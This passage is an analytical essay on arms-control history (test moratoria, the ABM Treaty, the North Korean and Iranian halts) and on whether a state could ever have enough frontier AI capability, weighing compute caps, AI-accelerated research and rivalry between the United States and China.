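Perkovich replies in *No Losers* that the influence runs both ways, since working on restraint can itself create or strengthen better relations. Dodge argues instead, in the newest defence of Gray, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), that negotiating never had any power of its own to improve relations between Washington and Moscow, and that Moscow used the talks to hold back the American programmes it found most troublesome.

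The test ban treaty of 1963 gives some support to each side. Talks had stalled until President Kennedy made a conciliatory speech that June, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and the three powers had a treaty within two months. Relations improved before the agreement, as Gray would expect. But Kennedy's speech had also called for a new effort on the test ban, so the prospect of restraint helped improve relations.

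### Easy treaties and hard ones

Gray thought that treaties fail, but most scholars of international law in the early 1990s had noticed that states nearly always keep the treaties they sign and rarely need to be punished into it. Some concluded that punishment hardly matters. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) used a story about school orchestras to explain why they thought this conclusion was mistaken.

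If governments mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep, a good record of compliance is weak evidence that they would keep a hard one. Suppose a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras, so she counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts. She might find few in either because the orchestras with less rehearsal time switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, so her count wouldn't show that rehearsals are a waste of money.

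Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far the treaty makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. The American promise in 1992 not to make more fissile material had almost no depth by this measure, because the reactors had already closed. Any promise about AI can be judged by the same measure.

Many Cold War agreements were similarly shallow. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles froze American and Soviet land-based launchers at roughly their existing level and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, signed in 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons is harder to judge. It cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union soon dissolved, so nobody knows how much of that cut was due to the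 treaty. Downs and colleagues compare the problem to using Germany's wartime behavior as the baseline for measuring NATO's achievements.

They use a model of trade to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent and agree to reduce it by the same amount. Each gains from the other's reduction, but would gain more in the short run by breaking the agreement and putting its own tariff back up. What deters it is the threat that its partner will then return to high tariffs for some number of periods, *n*. Breaking the treaty doesn't pay as long as

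one-off gain from cheating ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where δ is the value today of one unit of benefit next period. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 if the punishment lasts two periods, and it never exceeds 19 even if the punishment lasts for ever.

Before the treaty, each country had set its tariff at the level that suited it best, so it loses almost nothing from the first small reduction, much as a state with surplus plutonium loses almost nothing by forgoing another kilogram. It loses more from each further reduction. In the equations, doubling the reduction quadruples the temptation to cheat but less than doubles the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction, but even permanent punishment can't sustain one deeper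 than about 37 percent.

These figures are invented, and the pattern matters more than the numbers. Some real evidence supports it. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were at least several times the limit. The rules then changed to require special ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Almost all ships complied, although the tanks were expensive.

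Downs and colleagues allow one important exception. States can cooperate deeply without much enforcement if something changes what they want, such as new technology or political upheaval at home. The end of the Cold War was such a change, and the largest cuts in fissile material came with it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In both theories so far, states refuse limits because they value what they would lose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the difficulty to inspection instead. In their model, one state might arm and its rival wants to be sure that it doesn't. The inspected state must open up enough for the rival to catch any cheating. But if it opens up too far, the rival learns things that would help it win a war or an arms race, and may decide to use them. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter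 cheating.

The model implies that two rival states could always make a deal, however much the weapon was worth, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. With perfect inspection, each would see the other cheating at once and would respond as it would have with no agreement, so neither would risk anything by agreeing. Both would also save the cost of arming. A state could therefore stop making a weapon it still badly wanted, which contradicts the surplus claim.

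The model's result depends on the rival giving better terms to the state that gives up arming, in whatever dispute the weapons were meant to settle. Real governments find it hard to promise such concessions and even harder to maintain that promise over time. The model also leaves out domestic opponents who might object to the concessions.

There is still good evidence that inspection can wreck agreements. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, who wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid the old programmes and protected him. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In the 1930s the British government refused inspectors because they would have discovered how few weapons it had.

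Coe and Vaynman cite a ban on making fissile material as an example of a limit that should be fairly easy to inspect, because the plants are large, few and slow. So the difficulty of inspection can't be the whole reason the cutoff failed. The Joint Chiefs accepted lighter inspection in 1968 but still opposed the cutoff, because they might want more material later.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

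In 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years, while relations between them were bad and their arsenals were growing. The Soviet Union announced at the end of March that it would stop. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if Moscow and London did the same. All three then rushed through a last set of tests that autumn.

The United States still had much to learn from testing. The State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, an official study from that March, found that American designers were close to the practical limit for heavy warheads but had far to go with light ones. They wanted light warheads for the Polaris submarine missile and for shooting down incoming missiles. Further tests would also have reduced the fissile material needed in each small warhead. Without them, the study warned, the large numbers of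 warheads the armed forces wanted might take more material than the planned stockpile could reasonably supply. The government was therefore making its plutonium shortage worse by giving up tests. Its experts could not agree whether a halt would help or harm the United States overall, but they agreed that it should finish the 1958 series first.

In return Washington got a Soviet halt and some relief from foreign criticism. Fallout frightened people in many countries, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. That year Eisenhower complained that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". A halt also protected the American lead. The working group expected Soviet warheads to improve faster than American ones if testing continued, because Soviet designers had more catching up to do. Two years later Herter made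 the same argument for a cutoff.

Moscow's reasons for agreeing to stop while it was behind are less obvious. The working group thought that by the end of 1958 Soviet warheads would probably meet most of the country's major military needs. If so, the Soviet Union gave up less by halting than the United States did, at least measured against its own plans.

No inspectors checked the moratorium. Each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect explosions in the air but often missed small ones underground. The working group had said an adequate system would need about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China. Even with a network of seismic stations there, about 300 of the region's roughly 2,500 tremors each year might have been either earthquakes or bombs. The United States went years without testing even though it lacked the checks its own experts had called essential.

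Washington insisted on more for a permanent ban, and the negotiations stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. It first asked for 20 a year, then came down to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider as few as 5. Moscow never offered more than 3. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* adds that they might have exposed his exaggerated claims about Soviet weapons. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

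Little bound the states to the moratorium. Moscow promised in August 1959 not to test until another country did, *Time* reported. The American promise expired at the end of that year, and Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but he held off despite continued pressure from the Pentagon. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing eighteen months later, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Tsarapkin, the delegate who would later object to the cutoff on similar grounds, explained the resumption by saying that the United States was ahead in weapons development, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

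Kennedy resumed testing underground within about two weeks. The Americans found it painful to start again because they had taken apart much of their equipment for testing in the Pacific and Nevada. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, had described the weakness of such a response in an article that January, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Iklé described the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheat risks nothing by trying if the injured side only goes back to what it was doing before.

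The 1963 treaty then banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and allowed them underground. It protected the public from fallout, but Burr and Montford point out that it also made underground testing routine, which helped the superpowers keep improving their weapons. It restricted warhead development much less than the moratorium had.

### Missile defence

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend most of their territory against missiles. Many American officials wanted that right. In 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had proposed a missile defense system with a dozen sites. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build.

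Congress was much less keen. That August the Senate split evenly on paying for the first phase, which had two sites, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that Laird and Packard, at the Pentagon, then decided they would not get more than two sites soon, and began to support a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. When Congress seemed likely to pay for four sites, Laird and Packard wanted a treaty that allowed the United States four and the Soviet Union one. President Nixon eventually settled for two each, later reduced to one each.

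So the United States gave up something that its defence officials valued but Congress would not fund. When Nixon signed the treaty, it required the country to give up little that Congress would probably have paid for. In return, the United States got limits on a Soviet system that it could not have matched for political reasons. Both sides also avoided an arms race, which President Johnson had warned Moscow would bring "colossal costs". They could check the limits by satellite, without inspectors, because missile defence sites and their radars are large.

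Laird and Packard also made sure that a later government could change its mind. The treaty allowed research and some testing, and officials who shared their view insisted on a clause that let either side leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. According to Maurer, Laird and Packard treated the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployments until Americans were ready to build.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty constrained the United States more as time passed. By the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test advanced defences that the treaty restricted. By 2001 American leaders also wanted protection against the few missiles that North Korea or Iran might launch, and President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal that December. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying at the time, although the Soviet Union had earlier broken the treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk,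 a violation it later corrected.

The United States lost little by leaving the treaty. Dodge notes that the two countries signed a new treaty reducing their offensive forces soon afterwards. Perkovich thinks leaving damaged American credibility, because other governments learned that the United States could walk away from agreements without severe consequences. Both may be right. In the tariff model's terms, the punishment Russia could inflict was too small to hold a much stronger country to a treaty that had become deep.

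In this case, a leading power accepted a limit when it had little to lose, later wanted the weapon more, and withdrew. The fissile halts have not yet been tested this way, and none of the other cases comes as close to such a test.

### North Korea's plutonium freeze

In 1994 North Korea had almost no plutonium, perhaps enough for one or two bombs, and was preparing to make much more. It had a small working reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones that could together have supplied plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. That October it agreed with the United States to shut down the working reactor, stop building the other two and close its reprocessing plant. It also left about 8,000 used fuel rods unprocessed, though they contained enough plutonium for several more bombs.

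In exchange, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors, which are less suited to making weapon material, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. It also offered steps towards normal relations. North Korea was also under pressure. The Clinton administration had been seeking UN sanctions that summer and had considered bombing Yongbyon. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for Washington, later said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decision.

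IAEA inspectors lived near the site and watched the closed plants. The freeze held for eight years, during which the three reactors made no plutonium. North Korea was short of plutonium by all three standards set out earlier, and its construction programme showed that it had planned to make more. The freeze is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that a state stops only when it has enough.

North Korea still wanted a bomb, though. While inspectors watched Yongbyon, it was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. By then the promised reactors were years behind schedule. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003, and tested a plutonium bomb in 2006.

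North Korea's enrichment programme makes its sacrifice look smaller. Britain stopped making HEU in 1962, when it could get the material from the United States, and North Korea may have been willing to give up one way of making a bomb because it hoped to develop another. But for most of the eight years North Korea had no enriched uranium to use instead, and it could have had a substantial arsenal if it had finished the larger reactors.

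### Iran's enrichment limits

Iran denied that it wanted nuclear weapons, so the best measure of what it gave up is the enrichment it said it needed. In July 2014, during the negotiations, its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country would eventually need 190,000 separative work units a year to fuel its reactors. The July 2015 agreement left it with about 5,000 working, old-model centrifuges, which could produce fewer than 5,000 units a year. Khamenei may have inflated the figure for bargaining, but even a much smaller requirement would have been well above what Iran accepted.

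An interim deal in November 2013 had already stopped Iran from enriching uranium above 5 percent. Under the full agreement, Iran put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage, shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad, and removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium. It also agreed to keep its stock of enriched uranium below 300 kg and its enrichment below 3.67 percent for fifteen years.

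In return, Iran escaped most of the sanctions that had cut its oil sales and frozen its money overseas. IAEA inspectors monitored the whole chain of production, from the uranium mines to the centrifuge workshops. Enforcement was also unusually strong, because any of the major powers in the deal could bring back UN sanctions and no other state could veto the move. Downs and colleagues would predict this, because a deep agreement needs the threat of heavy penalties.

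The threat applied only to Iran. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 while Iran was keeping to it. Iran could punish him only by enriching more uranium, which it began to do the following year. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent, close to weapon grade. Perkovich wrote that the withdrawal had brought Iran much nearer to being able to make a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

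The North Korean and Iranian halts both lasted while the stronger side provided benefits in return. Neither ended because the weaker state had simply lost patience. The benefits depended on American politics. Opponents in Congress had resisted the North Korean deal from the start, and Trump had campaigned against the Iranian one.

### Stopping after the last test

France and China behaved much more as the surplus claim predicts during the 1990s negotiations for a complete test ban. France had paused its tests in 1992. President Jacques Chirac resumed them in September 1995, despite worldwide protests, to confirm a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations. After six explosions, he announced that France had what it needed. China kept testing throughout the negotiations, exploded its last device on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium from the next day. Both governments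 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

Even so, China was behind the United States when it stopped testing. It had carried out 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, and would have to design warheads with far less data. As with plutonium, it seems to have judged what it needed by its own plans and accepted being behind. It was also under pressure, because in 1995 the nuclear powers had promised a test ban to persuade other states to extend the NPT indefinitely.

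States often finish their urgent work before halting, even when halting means giving up something they still want. The three nuclear powers did this with testing in 1958. Finishing first can take much less time with testing than with production, because a state can settle most of its urgent questions in a few months of tests but may need ten years to make another 20 tonnes of plutonium.

### Were biological weapons useless?

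On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He asked for nothing in return, and the Soviet Union had made no promises. This appears to be the clearest case of a leading power giving up a weapon while it was ahead.

The usual explanation is that biological weapons were not worth keeping. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Laird, who fought hard for missile defence, supported giving up biological weapons, which his department saw little military use for.

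But American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread disease over very large areas, so it is too strong to call biological weapons "useless". Officials also worried that they were cheap. A poor country that could never afford a nuclear arsenal might use them to threaten a rich one, and American research was showing how to do it. The United States had reason to want the weapons discredited even if they worked, because they were worth more to weaker states than to Washington. A leading power can gain by giving up such a weapon even if it doesn't have a surplus.

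The Soviet Union plainly saw some value in biological weapons. It signed the convention banning them in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors. After the programme came to light, Britain and the United States set up a process with Russia to check that it had ended, but they never got the full access they wanted.

### What the costly halts had in common

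The table covers the four cases in which a government stopped something that at least part of it still wanted.

| | Testing, 1958–61 | Missile defence, 1972–2002 | North Korea, 1994–2002 | Iran, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for stopping | The rivals stopped too | The rival accepted the same limit | Oil and promised reactors | Relief from sanctions |
| Pressure | Public fear of fallout | Congress would not pay | Threat of sanctions and air strikes | Sanctions |
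| Danger both sides feared | Fallout | A ruinously expensive race | None of comparable weight | None of comparable weight |
| How it was checked | Each side's own instruments | Satellites | Inspectors | Inspectors |
| Who ended it | Soviet Union | United States | Both, after the secret enrichment | United States |

Every state that halted got something in return and was under some pressure to stop, and the other side could always check at least part of what it was getting. Only the superpowers faced a shared danger, and only the two weaker states, which were in no position to refuse, admitted inspectors. The superpowers admitted inspectors later, under the 1987 treaty that abolished their medium-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the treaty's narrower design, which let a sensor at a factory gate identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others. Gorbachev's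 change of course is at least as likely a reason. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* treats this kind of domestic political change as central to when rivals reach agreements.

These cases refute the surplus claim as a general law. North Korea stopped making plutonium when it had hardly any, and Iran accepted a fraction of the enrichment it said it needed. The claim is more accurate about how long halts last. The moratorium, the North Korean freeze and the Iranian limits all collapsed within about eight years, whereas the fissile halts, in which states gave up little, have lasted about thirty. The ABM Treaty also lasted thirty years, and its parties gave up little at first.

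The United States was the leading power in two of the four halts. It stopped nuclear testing for almost three years against the wishes of its military, which is the best example here of a leader stopping something it still valued. But the halt protected its lead, it could resume testing whenever it liked, and it kept producing warheads by the thousands during the halt. In 1972 it gave up missile defences that Congress was unwilling to fund.

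The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an older case that may go further. The United States and Britain, the two strongest naval powers, scrapped battleships and abandoned others that were still being built. They could verify the limits through spies and newspapers, because nobody can hide a battleship for the years it takes to build. They also kept their lead, since Japan accepted six tons of battleship for every ten allowed to each of them, in exchange for an American promise not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, because it was no longer willing to accept a smaller fleet.

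## Could a state ever have enough frontier AI capability?

Governments can count battleships and kilograms of plutonium, so they can work out how much would be enough, even if they later change their minds. AI capability has no comparable unit, though a state might still have as much as people in its offices and laboratories know how to use. It is harder to see how a state could have enough relative to a rival that keeps improving, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that the companies building frontier AI still want much more.

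### Stock, flow and requirement

A frontier model is a large file of numbers. A company sets those numbers by training the model, which means running enormous calculations over text and other data on thousands of specialised chips. Similar chips then run the finished model. Existing models and chips are therefore the nearest thing to a stock of fissile material, and training and research to the reactors and enrichment plants that add to it.

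| Fissile material | Nearest equivalent in AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stock: plutonium and HEU already made | Trained models and the chips that run them | A model can run in many copies at once |
| Flow: reactors and enrichment plants | Training and research | Better methods add capability without more chips |
| Requirement: material for planned warheads plus a reserve | The uses a government wants AI for | Nobody can list the uses in advance |
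| Marginal value: worth of one more kilogram | Worth of one further step in capability | Each step can also help researchers reach the next |

A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one warhead at a time, but a company can copy a model as often as it likes. The number of chips limits how much work the copies do, while the kind of work they can do depends on the quality of the model. A thousand copies of a model that can't solve a problem may not solve it either, so a state could have more chips than it can use and still want a better model.

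In this respect, improving a model is more like improving a warhead design by testing than like making plutonium. Designers sometimes reach a point where further tests add little, as French designers did in 1996. AI developers don't appear to be near such a limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on the group's combined index of AI capability. Its score was higher than the earlier trend predicted, though they caution that it is a single data point.

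### Uses without a list of targets

Nuclear planners can start from a list of targets, which is how an American panel could estimate in 1961 how much fissile material would be enough for retaliation. The amount was never fixed, since the Pentagon also wanted warheads to shoot down bombers, and China has come to think it needs a larger minimum force as its fear of American missile defences has grown. But each new warhead still needed a target or a mission, and planners eventually ran out of both.

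A government could want AI for medicine, tax collection, weapons design, spying and most other work that requires thinking. It could also want AI to help improve AI, whereas plutonium in a warhead doesn't speed up the production of more plutonium. A model that helps researchers train its successor is worth something even to a government with no other use for it.

Demand for frontier AI also comes from outside government. Nobody outside the weapons programmes had much use for weapon-grade plutonium, so demand fell when planners wanted less of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects private organisations with a financial stake to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would end a limit. A defence ministry could decide it had enough AI while companies, and the treasury that taxes them, still wanted more.

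### A lead that wears away

Plutonium lasts for millennia, and even tritium, whose decay made governments reluctant to stop producing it, takes about 12 years to decay by half. Finke estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. If the United States stopped and China kept up its pace, China would catch up in about that time, or somewhat longer if its developers had been learning from American models. A tritium stock would lose about 3 percent in seven months.

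The comparison is not exact, because an old model can still do everything it could when it was finished. A state that wants AI only to translate documents loses nothing when a rival builds a better model. A state with a capability that others lack loses only that advantage when they catch up, much as the American lead in plutonium shrank in the 1960s while the American stock grew.

Old capabilities also become cheap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Software attacks show how this affects security. Software makers often publish a fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. This used to take considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI experiment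 in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It could not do the same to Google's Chrome.

A government that stopped at its current level of AI would therefore see that level spread to others, including criminals. If they used it for attacks, the government might need better AI for defence than it had planned for, even though its own ambitions had not changed.

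### What a limit on computing power leaves running

Most proposals to limit frontier AI would cap the computing power used to train a model, because large collections of chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Finke points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use now would not pause AI. Developers would keep finding better training data and more efficient methods, which would give them more capable models from the same amount of computing.

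Suppose an agreement caps training at 100 units of computing power, and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result every year. After three years, a developer using 100 units could match what had originally taken

100 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 800 units.

To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to 12.5 units over the same three years. The halving time is invented, and progress might slow if the cap also stopped researchers from running large experiments. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, accepts the general point and suggests that governments should ideally update any threshold as methods improve.

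Weapon designers also learned to use less plutonium, but decades of work at most halved the amount in a warhead. A state that stopped making plutonium therefore knew roughly how many warheads its stock could ever supply. Under a fixed cap on AI training, a state could not make a similar estimate of what it had given up or what its rival could still achieve.

This makes a cap easier to accept, since the signatories would keep much of the progress they wanted. The 1963 test ban was similar in that it still allowed underground testing. But if a government signed because it had to give up little, that would not show it had enough AI.

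### How much another step is worth

Some of the best evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, measures how well AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, do research tasks delegated by the company's staff. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

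These figures look more like a shortage than a surplus. Agents failed at more than half of the shorter tasks and about two-thirds of the longer ones, so the company would gain from an agent that failed less often. Results also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

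OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access. This measures how much they valued the agents they already had, and a government could likewise value its plutonium highly without wanting another kilogram. Rising use is better evidence that people want more. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values that use at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but researchers don't pay those prices themselves, so they may run agents on work that isn't worth the cost.

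The value of AI to AI research is harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Even at the lower figures, a better model would be worth having partly because it helps its developer build the next one sooner.

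Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work, so it evidently thinks even a small advance in knowledge would be valuable to them.

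Chip purchases also suggest that AI companies are far from having enough computing power. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Although growth has slowed, companies are still buying more each quarter than the last. American planners, by contrast, began closing reactors in 1964, when they no longer needed full production of fissile material. AI chips are also becoming better at running agents. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

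All this describes what companies want, which may differ from what a government needs. Codebreaking is a clearer example for a state. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or message is genuine. HAWK was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding it was not an expert in the mathematics HAWK relies on.

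The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys that an attacker can use to break them faster. The attack halves the effective size of a key, so HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as safe as before. For the smallest version, the expected work of breaking a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

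Anthropic told the designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government. An intelligence agency that found such a weakness in a widely used code might have kept it secret and used it to impersonate websites or officials its targets trusted. The advantage would last until a rival used its own model to find the same weakness or users switched to another code, so much of the value would come from finding the weakness first.

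Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A government setting its AI requirement in mid-2025 would have had little reason to include codebreaking. If it had stopped then because its known uses were covered, it would have missed an ability that any intelligence agency would want.

### Slow institutions

The best argument that a state may soon have enough frontier AI capability is that models improve within months, while a ministry or hospital takes years to change its procedures. An institution that can't yet use what current models offer gains little for now from a better one, just as a state whose warhead factories are already at full capacity gains little from another tonne of plutonium.

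Anthropic's other codebreaking result gives some support. Its model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to check that the method was correct. They weren't cryptographers, and experts might have been quicker, but Anthropic expects checking to become a bottleneck in the field. OpenAI had similar trouble with mathematical results it released on 6 October. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

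Li and Bye (2026) think there could also be a glut of AI agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, they estimate that chips produced over the next two years could run enough top-quality agents to supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million people in office and professional work of the kind agents do. On cautious assumptions, running those agents for customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers would earn roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. However, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI found that demand for models' output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

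A glut of agents would be a surplus in quantity. Companies might then buy fewer chips, but they would also have idle chips to use for research. A backlog of unchecked results also makes some improvements more valuable, because a model that made fewer mistakes, or could prove its answers in a form a computer can check, would reduce the backlog. The HAWK attack was much easier to confirm than the AES one because the researchers could run it and see whether it worked.

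Present models may well be enough, or close to enough, for institutions' current uses. Once a government also plans for later uses and wants a reserve, the argument mostly supports waiting. The government could halt for some years with modest losses while its institutions caught up, but it would expect to want more capability afterwards. The argument is weakest when a state compares itself with a rival. A hospital system may need a decade to absorb AI, but an intelligence agency or an AI laboratory needs only a few skilled people and access to the model. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year.

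### Narrow tools

A government could instead decide what kind of AI it wants and stop there. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, argued for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, broad generality and the freedom to act on their own. He thinks people could get most of the benefits they want from powerful tools without that combination. His main reason for the limit is the danger from AI itself, but the limit also defines how much capability is enough.

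In an open letter in March 2023, the institute had made a more temporary version of the case. It asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and suggested that society could enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems it had. The laboratories did not pause. Whatever the risks, it is now hard to argue that GPT-4 was all anyone would want.

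One advantage of stopping at narrow AI tools is that a single task can be finished. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Once such a tool is as accurate as a laboratory measurement, further accuracy is worth little, and its owner has something like a nuclear state's surplus of fissile material. A government that wanted AI only for a list of such tasks could complete the list and then stop.

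Users don't seem to divide their work neatly between specialised and general models. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialised tools like AlphaFold. Biologists use the general models to review literature, write and code, which suggests that these models add to the specialised tools instead of replacing them. They could manage without a better general model, but they would lose something they value. The HAWK attack also came from a general model, which read the earlier research, designed experiments and wrote its own checks.

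So narrow tools could be enough for many of the uses a government has now. They are less likely to be enough for its plans, because much of a general system's value comes from uses nobody has planned. Nor do they end competition with a rival, since a codebreaking tool is worth improving for as long as the rival keeps improving its codes. Aguirre's limit would work between rivals only if each believed the other was keeping to it. Finke, citing an earlier essay by Aguirre, notes that a refusal ever to build certain systems implies an agreement with no end date, and that such agreements usually let their members leave.

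### Parity with a rival

Perhaps a state would have enough AI if it had as much as its rival. The Joint Chiefs reasoned somewhat like this in 1961, when they were willing to accept a shortage of fissile material because the Soviet shortage would be worse. If much of the American demand for AI comes from fear of China, and much of China's from fear of the United States, a limit on both would reduce what each needs. Both could then have enough even if AI could still be made more capable.

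The United States and China would not start out equal, however. The United States leads by about seven months in models and by much more in chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The true gap may be a little smaller, because trade data cited by Stewart suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Even if both countries had identical models, the United States could run several times as many copies. A halt today would therefore preserve an American lead, as the cutoff proposals of 1960 would have, and China could object as Moscow did then. If China insisted on catching up first, a halt would require the United States to let it.

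Parity is also hard to recognise. Governments can argue over how many tonnes of plutonium a rival has, but they measure it in the same unit. AI capability has no such agreed unit, and comparisons are uncertain even between models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's index gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model that attacked HAWK was still unreleased at the time, as a cryptography blog's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, so a rival judging by released models would have underestimated US capability.

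Threats from a rival could also limit a state's AI capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for a research institute that favours a global halt, describes a world in which countries keep AI at safe levels by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In that world, a state would stop at the level its rival would tolerate, whether or not it had enough capability. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable, because each side would need to see the other's projects clearly and be able to damage them, and they think it carries a high risk of war.

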